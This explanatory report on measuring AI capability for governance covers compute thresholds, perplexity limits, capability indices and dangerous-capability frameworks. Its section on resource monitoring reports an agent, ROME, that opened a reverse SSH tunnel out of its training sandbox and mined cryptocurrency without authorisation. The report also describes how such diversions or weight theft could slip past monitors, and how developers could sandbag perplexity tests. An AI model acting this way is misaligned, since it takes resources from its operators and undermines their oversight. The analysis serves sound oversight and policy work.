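Lowering the threshold as efficiency improves would solve the first problem but make the second worse. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs $7 million. If efficiency tripled each year, the same result would cost about $800,000 after two years. They also cite a finding that the computing available per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, which would halve the cost again to about $400,000. If efficiency instead improved sixfold each year, the cost would be about $100,000, including the savings from cheaper computing.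 These figures leave out staff and failed experiments, and Heim and Koessler call their price for renting chips rather optimistic. Even so, a threshold lowered to keep covering the same capability would soon apply to university laboratories.

Heim and Koessler reply that the compute threshold might not need to fall this fast. The same capability may become less dangerous as people learn to defend against it, for example by using AI to repair software flaws before anyone exploits them. On that view, regulators would need to lower the threshold no faster than efficiency improves. They could also be justified in raising it if better evidence showed that models just above it were fairly harmless.

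### Ability that the count leaves out

Better training methods gradually make a compute threshold less effective. Developers can also make a model more capable in ways that add little to its training compute or aren't counted toward it.

Sources differ on whether to count compute used in post-training. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining compute, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much, and at most about 14%, in the large models they knew of. An explanatory passage in the AI Act instead counts all compute meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The choice can matter for models near the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If a model uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP in pretraining and another 14% in post-training, its total is about 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, so it exceeds the threshold only if post-training is counted.

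More recent evidence weakens the assumption that the most capable model is always the one with the most training compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally less capable model from the same company. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI had found it more productive to spend on reinforcement learning than on another, larger pretraining run. Epoch expected later models to use more compute again. GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 were both probably above 10^25 FLOP, so the EU's filter would still have caught them, but the estimate counts against using compute to rank models.

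Distillation is another way to use less compute. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and it picks up much of the larger model's skill. Suppose a teacher model with 500 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens of training text. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this uses 10^24 FLOP. Training a student with 10 billion parameters on that text and four trillion other tokens uses another 3 × 10^23. The total is about an eighth of the EU's threshold, unless the count includes the compute used to train the teacher. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation and the reuse of existing models among the ways developers could stay below regulatory thresholds.

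A model's ability also depends on how much compute it uses at run time. With more compute, it can reason at greater length, or make many attempts and keep the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that extra run-time compute could lift a model from below a threshold to the level of models above it. The paper adds that someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its usual run-time compute might not be able to use most of it well, because gains level off until researchers find better techniques.

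Adding run-time compute to the training total would not solve this. If the planned 100-billion-parameter model makes 10,000 attempts at a problem, writing a million tokens each time, it uses 2 × 10^21 FLOP. That may let it solve a problem it could not solve in one attempt, but it is only about 0.02% of the training compute. All users' combined run-time compute would match the training compute after about 45 trillion tokens, but that total would mainly measure the model's popularity. A useful run-time threshold would have to apply to each task or user, and regulators would need to monitor how people use the model as well as how its developer made it.

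### Hooker's critique

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed threshold to be useful. No government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations over some other figure. Some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private training data, become more common as models get larger, even in models far below either threshold. Hooker also points out that the rules did not clearly define which operations to count, which leaves room for manipulation.

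Her evidence includes small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Aya 23 8B, which easily beats BLOOM 176B with less than 5% as many parameters. This shows that parameter count is a poor guide to ability, but it is weaker evidence that compute is too, because a small model may have used just as much compute in training. By the formula above, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses as much compute as one with 176 billion parameters trained on about 680 billion tokens. Hooker's point about data quality and better methods doesn't depend on this comparison, and the efficiency figures above support it.

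Heim and Koessler say that her paper lacks nuance about what the thresholds are for. A threshold used as a filter has to separate models worth testing from the far larger number that almost certainly aren't, which is easier than predicting what a given model will do. For harms that occur at any scale, they favour rules that apply regardless of training compute. This answers the objection about toxic text, but it doesn't help with a small, efficient model that has a dangerous skill. As training methods improve, such models become more likely to fall below the threshold.

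Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that a threshold gives developers another incentive to find ways of using less compute. Heim and Koessler would answer that a developer who simply trains for less time gets a weaker model. That is true if the developer cuts compute tenfold, but one who is 5% over the threshold could train on slightly less text and get a model that is hardly any weaker.

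Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, think the EU's compute threshold measures the wrong thing. In finance, systemic risk comes largely from connections between institutions, through which one failure can set off others. By analogy, a modest model that many hospitals or banks depend on could cause more widespread disruption than an enormous one that few people use. The Annex XIII criteria on business and end users partly cover this, but Hacker and colleagues object that the Act still ties systemic risk to the most advanced models. Even if training compute predicted capability perfectly, it would be a poor way to find the risk they describe.

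### Adjusting the threshold or choosing a different one

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that the numbers must change. The simplest method is for a regulator to review them regularly, as the AI Act allows. Regular review lets the regulator take new evidence into account, but the Commission's hesitation over the 10^25 threshold shows how slow the process can be.

An automatic rule would be faster. Heim and Koessler suggest a line at one tenth of the compute of the largest known model, which would rise as the largest training runs grew. This would keep attention on new and poorly understood models, but a single company could raise the line for its competitors by training one enormous model. Last year's models could also fall below the line while they were still dangerous. Hooker would instead set the line at a percentile of the models released each year, and replace compute alone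 with an index of several measures. A percentile would keep the share of models under scrutiny constant, even though the share that is dangerous could vary from year to year.

Evaluators can also adjust the compute figure for better methods. Effective compute is the amount a developer would have needed to get the same performance with older methods. If a model used 5 × 10^24 FLOP with methods three times as efficient as those of a reference year, its effective compute would be 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This corrects for the erosion in the table, but evaluators must first choose a measure of performance and then test the model on it, so the figure is no longer available before training. Heim and Koessler recommend it for companies' internal use but not yet for regulation.

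A threshold can also apply to the developer. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies by features such as their spending on AI research and development. A company above the threshold would have duties covering all its work, including small distilled models and systems it uses only internally. Efficiency gains would matter less, since the leading companies tend to spend what they save on further research. California's law combines the two approaches by using compute to identify developers and revenue to decide which have the heaviest duties.

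Revenue and spending thresholds can cover different companies. A new company with several billion dollars from investors and no product yet would fall below a revenue threshold but exceed a spending threshold. Neither would cover a small group that builds a dangerous model cheaply from someone else's published weights. A developer-based threshold also doesn't show which of a large company's many models to test first, so regulators would still need a measure for individual models, and compute would be an obvious candidate.

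### Resource use as a live signal

Training compute is a total for a whole training run. Developers and cloud companies can also monitor resources minute by minute, during training and after release. They look for usage that differs from what a particular job should need, which might mean that an agent, an employee or an intruder is doing something unauthorised.

| Resource | What unusual use might reveal | Innocent explanations |
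|---|---|---|
| Processors | Mining, or an unapproved copy of a model | Software faults, a change in workload |
| Network traffic | Contact with outside machines, theft of weights | Software downloads, backups |
| Number of agents | An agent that has launched others without permission | A large job divided into many parts |
| Energy | Heavy computing that doesn't appear in the work records | Cooling, ageing equipment |

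*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how one of these signals exposed an AI agent. A team linked to Alibaba was using reinforcement learning to train ROME, an agent for programming and other computer tasks, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic appeared to be probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations kept returning at irregular times across several runs. When the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, they found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. They also found in the logs that the agent had started the actions that caused the traffic.

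In one instance, the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. This is an outgoing connection that lets an outside computer reach back in, so it gets around a firewall that mainly blocks incoming traffic. The agent had also used some of the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency. The team says that it did not ask for the tunnel or the mining in its prompts, and that the tasks required neither.

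In the case The Block reported under the headline *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*, the first warning came from a firewall alert about network traffic. The team's software could already report how many resources each sandbox (the closed environment in which an agent runs) was using, but the warning did not come from there. The case is therefore better evidence for monitoring network connections than for metering processors.

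The team doesn't report how often the agent did these things, how much processor time it diverted or whether it earned any money. The team describes the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning but doesn't explain how mining would have helped the agent to earn rewards. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) presents the episode as the team's own findings, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

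A compute filter would also have missed ROME. According to The Block, it has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion at a time, so a developer would need more than 500 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Part of its training resembled distillation, since the team used about 300 billion tokens of recorded tasks carried out by stronger models, including Claude. Though far below the EU's threshold, ROME still opened a hidden connection out of its training environment. It may not have been capable of causing a catastrophe, but developers shouldn't limit this kind of monitoring to their largest models.

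Banerjee and Raju (2026) also propose a more elaborate approach in *CENTRY*. Their statistical model compares an AI system's expected behaviour with its actual behaviour and estimates how much of the risk comes from its data, its hardware and its algorithms. If the estimated risk from hardware rose, the model could restrict the hardware available to the system. The proposal is mainly theoretical, and Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behaviour alone may not reveal which of the three sources is responsible.

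### What resource use can miss

How much an alarm means depends on the agent's task. A single outgoing connection from a training sandbox that has no reason to contact the outside world is strong evidence that something is wrong. An unauthorised connection is hard to pick out when the agent's job includes browsing the web and installing software, because thousands of connections may be normal. Developers can make alarms more informative by giving each job a short list of permitted destinations and a fixed limit on the processors and agents it can use.

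Small diversions of compute can go unnoticed because normal use varies. Suppose processor use in a cluster of 10,000 A100 chips varies by 1% from hour to hour. An agent could then occupy 100 chips without causing an unusual change in the total. Even at a tenth of full speed, those chips could generate about 300 billion tokens a week from a model with 3 billion active parameters, which is enough to run many agents. Comparing each chip's activity with the list of approved jobs would detect such diversions better than measuring total processor use. An electricity meter for the whole building would detect them less well, and couldn't distinguish cryptocurrency mining from training.

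Network limits can slow the theft of a model's weights, but they protect small models less well. At two bytes per parameter, a 100-billion-parameter model is 200 gigabytes, which would take more than two days to send at one megabyte a second. A 30-billion-parameter model would take about 17 hours, or less if the thief compressed it first.

Many harmful acts need hardly any resources. An agent can delete a database with one command or send a stolen password in one short message. It can also do harm within its approved computing budget, because writing an attack for a criminal takes about as much computing as writing ordinary software. Counting agents can likewise miss harm done by authorised agents. In July 2026, for example, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation for which they were authorised. The developer's meters also will not register a copy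 of the model running on somebody else's computers.

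## Monitoring general ability with a single measure

A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as training methods improve. Pretraining loss reflects those improvements, because it falls when a developer uses more compute or uses the same amount more efficiently. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures and proposed that all leading developers track this measure. He also wants them to agree not to go below certain values until people can better understand and monitor what AI models do.

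### How to calculate loss and perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave probability p to the token that did come next, its loss on that token is −ln p. The pretraining loss L is the average over a text the model has not seen:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(next token)

Here T is the number of tokens in the text. Suppose a text has three tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. Its losses are 0.69, 0.11 and 2.30, and the average is 1.03. Most of that comes from the third token, because the model gave it a low probability.

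Perplexity is e^L, or about 2.8 in this example. It is the number of equally likely options that would leave the model just as uncertain. A model choosing among ten equally likely next tokens has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1 (HeadTopics, *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*, a Japanese news article).

OpenAI publishes the log-perplexity, which is L itself. The figures are probably natural logarithms, since the company equates log-perplexity with cross-entropy loss, which training software conventionally computes with natural logarithms. If so, GPT-3.5's value of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7. In base 2 it would be 2.0.

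The result also depends on the text used for testing. OpenAI tests its base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained, on a fixed snapshot of company code kept out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki chose these figures because the company relies on them most. He concedes that code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

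### The published values and Pachocki's argument

The table gives the main values, with the perplexity worked out on the assumption of natural logarithms.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | below 0.8 | below 2.2 | Strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
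| An upgraded model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| Next window | 0.68 to 0.7 | 2.0 | Further major abilities, of unknown kind |

Pachocki argues that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining, and that prompting and post-training draw them out. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, because likely tokens can be stored in fewer bits. At a loss of 0.99, a thousand tokens of code take about 1,430 bits, and at 0.76 they take about 1,100. To save those bits, the model has to learn regularities that help it predict the text. Learning spelling and grammar is enough at first, but further savings are harder to find. For example, a model will better predict the expected output in a software test if it can work out what the software does. On this view, a model gains new abilities as it gets better at prediction, without being trained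 specifically for them.

He also thinks that loss will stay informative for longer than benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. By the time of GPT-4, models had nearly reached the maximum score on most of the benchmarks that researchers had used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Most of today's benchmarks would be of little use for testing GPT-2 and GPT-3, which would fail almost everything. But developers can calculate the loss of all these models on the same text.

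Pachocki expects AI to speed up research on pretraining itself, perhaps as soon as 2027. He points to mathematics as an example. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and that answers to long-standing questions began to come one after another once it upgraded to a model at about 0.76. Deep learning may also contain simple ideas that people have missed for years. OpenAI's loss fell much faster in 2026 than before, but the company credits this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, so the faster fall is weak evidence for the speedup he predicts. His point about measurement doesn't depend on that speedup, because a base model's loss means the same thing whether people or AI systems designed the model.

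Pachocki expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well as loss falls, and he doubts that AI's help with monitoring will keep up with its help with pretraining. He therefore proposes a first common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would stay above it until they reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the tools that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They would then agree on another limit. He expects new abilities in the window of 0.68 to 0.7, but he did not propose that window as the limit or set a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The proposal also leaves open how to measure the milestone and who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*,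 which cites Reuters.

OpenAI endorsed the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that the essay is credited to chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and OpenAI. The essay calls perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" and recommends using it alongside other evaluations. To pass the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that they can still monitor their models. The essay also calls for limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people. Perplexity alone can't set such a limit because, unlike an IQ score, it isn't defined by comparison with people. For example, a log-perplexity of 0.7 on company code doesn't show how a model compares with a programmer.

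### Comparing models that divide text differently

Each developer uses its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. In the LessWrong forum post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This lowers the average loss per token, since each token carries less information and is easier to predict. Comparing loss per token directly would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit than they are.

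Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250 | 320 |
| Loss per token | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Total loss | 200 | 224 |
| Loss per byte | 0.200 | 0.224 |

Model B has a lower loss per token than Model A but predicts the text worse, because its total loss is higher. B would need a loss per token of 0.625 to match A. If regulators set a limit of 0.7 per token, B would already have reached it, while A could keep improving until its total loss fell to 175. A model with B's tokenizer would need a loss of about 0.55 per token to predict the text that well.

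Dividing the total by the number of bytes removes this distortion, because the text's byte count doesn't depend on the tokenizer. OpenAI's staff quickly replied that such an adjustment is not hard and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal. Davidmanheim accepts that the wording allows for an adjustment, but objects that someone who wants a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

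Comparisons of loss per byte still depend on the choice of text. A model trained largely on code will do better on code than an equally able model trained largely on prose. OpenAI's models may have an advantage on OpenAI's own codebase if their training data included similar code. Test text that leaked into the training data would also lower a model's loss. Evaluators have to agree on how much preceding text each model sees, since more context usually makes the next token easier to predict.

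Developers can avoid some of this by testing their models on the same text. Microsoft AI reports that its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's evaluation dataset, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to HeadTopics. Companies can therefore make such comparisons when they cooperate, although Microsoft's AI chief warns that different companies' scores aren't directly comparable. The result also offers a way to test Pachocki's claim that loss largely determines what a base model can become. If he is right, MAI-2 Base should reach roughly the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol after similar post-training.

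To make a limit enforceable, an independent evaluator could hold several secret texts, including prose and code from many sources, and measure the loss per byte of every company's models on them. The evaluator would need access to the base models, which companies that sell AI services generally do not share.

### Abilities that loss does not register

A more serious problem is that pretraining loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason step by step greatly increases its abilities without lowering its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar scores. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely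 from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and it fell by a very large amount from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2.

If developers had agreed in 2023 to stay close to GPT-4's loss of 0.91, OpenAI could have kept the agreement and still built GPT-5.2. A limit on loss therefore needs a second limit, either on what finished models can do or on post-training itself. OpenAI does call for other evaluations alongside perplexity, but it hasn't yet specified what those evaluations would limit.

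Even within pretraining, the size of an improvement is hard to interpret. Real text is never fully predictable, so the loss can't fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. Suppose the minimum loss on OpenAI's code is 0.5. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would then remove 23% of the avoidable loss. If the minimum is 0.65, the same step would remove 55%. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in ability near the minimum. The loss curve could therefore flatten just as the models were becoming more dangerous, and a regulator who didn't know the minimum might mistake this for a slowdown.

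Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, as Pachocki admits and as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, stresses in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes. The published pairings of loss and ability come from one company's models, and OpenAI made the pairings after it knew what the models could do. They support the claim that lower loss brings new abilities, but they don't show whether a model with a loss of 0.69 will be better at biology, persuasion or any other worrying ability. Pachocki treats this uncertainty as a reason for caution, since OpenAI may not yet be testing for the abilities that appear. That is a reasonable argument for stopping to test at some agreed loss, but a weaker one for choosing 0.7 over 0.72.

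According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers point out that a low loss also doesn't prove that a model is accurate. If people often repeat a false claim, a model that predicts their writing well will predict that claim too.

Some of the curve's shape may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this. Mowshowitz doubts it, though he notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out data. A few unusual files can shift the average of a small sample, but OpenAI tests every model on the same files, so some of this error should cancel out when it compares the models.

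He also mentions that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has roughly twice the vocabulary, so it tends to split a text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If it produced 5% fewer tokens from OpenAI's code, a real improvement from 0.91 to 0.855 would look like one from 0.91 to 0.90. This could make progress after GPT-4 look slower than it was. It would not explain the steep drop in 2026, unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again, to one that produces more tokens.

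### Replies to the proposed limit

Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calls perplexity a natural measure for many ways of pacing AI development and hopes other companies will publish their perplexity figures. A colleague who posts as Tenobrus is unsure that perplexity is the right measure for pacing but prefers it to compute, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

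Mowshowitz supports perplexity as one measure among several, but thinks it misses "at least half the picture". He wants all leading developers to publish their figures even if nobody can compare them across companies yet, because the trend within one family of models matters most at first. Tracking that trend is the most defensible use of the measure, since most of the comparison problems disappear when the text and tokenizer stay the same. A sudden drop is then a reason for the developer to test more widely before anyone uses the model. Mowshowitz also asks Anthropic to explain its position, because the company has said it prefers capability evaluations but has not named a specific alternative.

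Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks that a limit on perplexity would be easy to game, because developers would want some models to look weaker than they are. He suspects that they could raise a model's perplexity while barely affecting the abilities they care about. For example, a developer could take 10% of the probability from the model's predictions and spread it over the whole vocabulary. This would raise the loss by about 0.1, from 0.69 to 0.79, but the model would nearly always rank the same token first. The developer could later undo the change with a line of code. An evaluator with access to the model's weights could probably detect this trick. It would be harder to prove that a developer had left out some kinds of training data to do badly on a known test.

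Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be easy, but thinks perplexity is still harder to game than most plausible alternatives. Using a secret and varied set of texts would also help.

Stein-Perlman also objects to any limit based on models' ability. While developers held back from training a more capable model, they would keep discovering better methods, and a rival who stole those methods could quickly pass the limit. He knows of no way to get strong evidence that going further is safe. He would prefer caps on compute or, failing that, a required delay before deployment. Caps on compute would slow experiments as well as large training runs, so they address his first objection better than a limit on loss does. But regulators would have to keep lowering a cap as methods improved, as they would a compute threshold. Davidmanheim would start by halting all training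 until developers agree on rules.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Monitors can also measure general ability by testing finished models. The results include the gains from post-training, but they are available later than a pretraining loss and depend on how well testers elicit a model's abilities.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines results from nearly 40 benchmarks. Few models have taken all of them, and the difficulty varies too much for a simple average to mean anything. Epoch instead fits a statistical model in which a model's expected score on a benchmark is

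1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all these values together from the scores it has.

This lets Epoch compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a newer one scores 88%. If a is 1, the newer model is two units more able. On a harder benchmark with the same a, the newer model scores 12% and a third, the newest, scores 50%, which puts the newest another two units ahead. It is therefore four units above the old model, although the two share no benchmark. The published index uses a different scale, on which GPT-5 has a value of 150, so a point has no meaning outside the index.

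Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-4 at 125.8 on the index and o1, an early reasoning model, at 142.3. Epoch's page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives that model 167. Epoch estimates the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. The index rose 24 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5 while OpenAI's loss hardly changed, so it showed a large change that was not visible in the loss.

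The index still works when one benchmark saturates, as long as others are hard enough to separate the best models. In the example, the newest model should score about 98% on the easy benchmark, and a model two units more able should score 99.8%. If 2% of the benchmark's answer key is wrong, that difference may be impossible to see. As more benchmarks saturate, the index scores of the best models depend on a few hard tests and any errors in them.

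Scores also depend on testing conditions. OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model scored 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, using a Python tool and a high level of reasoning, whereas Epoch's own evaluation gave 11%. An index would rank the model differently depending on which figure it used. A single number can also hide an unusual profile, since a model that is weak at most subjects but very good at hacking could still have an unremarkable score.

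### METR's time horizon

METR measures ability in units that are easier to understand. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and related fields, and has AI agents try the same tasks. For each agent, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. If an agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, and the curve fits well, its horizon is four hours. The horizon describes how long people take, so the agent may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

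A 50% success rate may be too low for work where mistakes have serious consequences, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. The agent in this example has a 50% horizon of four hours but an 80% horizon of one hour.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR reported time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, but a full 20% reduction would still leave GPT-5's horizon nearly 50 times GPT-4's. Like the ECI, METR's measure showed a large advance while OpenAI's loss was almost flat.

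The last clearly usable figures are from early 2026. METR estimates a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When an agent succeeds on nearly all the tasks, including the longest, there are too few failures to show where its success rate falls to 50%. A small change in the results, or in the method of fitting the success curve, can then move the estimate by many hours.

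METR could add longer tasks, but people would have to do them first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says the horizon has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow 64-fold in two years, from 16 hours to 1,024. A skilled person working 40 hours a week would take about six months to complete one task of that length, and METR would need completion times for many of them.

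## Monitoring dangerous capabilities

A model with a time horizon of 16 hours can do long software tasks, but that figure doesn't show whether it could break into a hospital's network or help someone make a toxin. Evaluators have to test for such abilities directly, so they choose a few dangerous capabilities and measure each one separately.

The best argument for this approach is that most safeguards target specific dangers. A developer that finds its model can help with toxins can block certain chemistry questions, and one that finds its model can attack networks can reserve those skills for vetted security firms. A high score on a general index wouldn't show either developer what to restrict. A good test of a dangerous capability also measures something closer to the harm than training compute or pretraining loss, so inferring the risk from the result takes fewer uncertain steps. The drawback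 is that someone has to think of each danger beforehand, and each needs its own tests and experts.

Companies therefore keep their lists short. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three areas most closely: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A second list covers abilities that OpenAI thinks need more research first, such as carrying out a long attack without human direction.

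### From a threat model to a safeguard

Suppose evaluators worry that a criminal gang will use a model to steal customer records from companies. In their threat model, the gang has a few programmers but no specialists. To succeed, the gang must find a weakness, get into a company's network, reach the computer that holds the records, and copy them before anyone notices.

The evaluators then ask which of these steps stops such gangs today. A model that helps a gang get in adds little if the gang can easily buy stolen passwords. But if most gangs get in and then fail to reach the records, a model that can reach the records for them would make many more attacks succeed.

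Next, the evaluators build test tasks. They can plant flaws in a program to test the first step, and build a small closed network to test the third. Testing each step separately takes little effort and shows where a model fails, but the results are weaker evidence of whether it could carry out a whole attack. A model that succeeds at each of four steps 80% of the time would complete all four 41% of the time if the steps were independent. The steps usually aren't independent, since an early mistake may alert the defenders, and a capable model may find a way around a step it can't do.

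Elicitation can greatly change the result. Evaluators should allow as many attempts as an attacker could make. They also read the records of failed attempts in case a broken tool caused the failure. In Project Naptime, Google's researchers raised the score on one class of tests in a published cyber benchmark from 5% to 100% with fairly basic techniques. A company with an alert threshold of 50% would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two scores.

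A company first describes its threshold in words, such as "can do the work of the specialists a gang lacks", and then chooses a test score that suggests a model may be close to it. The score should leave a safety margin, including room for progress before the next test. The company decides in advance what it will do when a model reaches that score. If a model is far from the threshold, a test of precursor skills may be enough.

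### The levels in three companies' frameworks

OpenAI uses two levels in each of its three areas. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm. It reaches Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI has to put safeguards on a High model before deploying it, and on a Critical model even during development. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard, its framework requires it to halt further development.

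Anthropic sets out its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company had recently updated two of them, for novel biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", and the table gives those from the September 2025 version.

| Area | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
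|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Meaningfully helps novices create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one without human help when connected to equipment | Separate thresholds for known and for novel weapons | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe harm; also covers nuclear and radiological weapons |
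| Cyber | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | No formal threshold in the policy that applied to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe harm |
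| AI research | Equivalent to giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or can replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost |

The companies mostly agree about which areas matter, but their thresholds are hard to compare. Models that doubled a company's pace of research would cross Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI judges how much a model helps with weapons by comparing it with the tools available in 2021, so a model can count as helpful even if a newer product already offers the same help. Words like "meaningfully" and "severe" also leave room for judgement, so two evaluators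 could agree about every test result but disagree about whether a model had reached the threshold.

### How Astra came to be rated Critical

OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, as High in cybersecurity. In the first week of August 2026, it tested an unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says that the company concluded the night before, based on these tests and experts' assessments, that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra.

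This takes less evidence than showing that Astra had reached the level. Acting on the doubt was sensible, because testing a model on "many" well-defended critical systems would take a long time, and OpenAI would have been developing a possibly Critical model in the meantime. But the announcement gives no test scores, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the evidence was.

OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training and evaluation. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and can trigger a security response that interrupts risky activity. OpenAI did not announce a halt to all development of Astra. Its framework would require such a halt if OpenAI had specified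 no safeguards for the Critical level.

On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Two days later, it began releasing the model to selected organisations. A Critical rating therefore changes the conditions under which OpenAI can release a model but does not forbid release.

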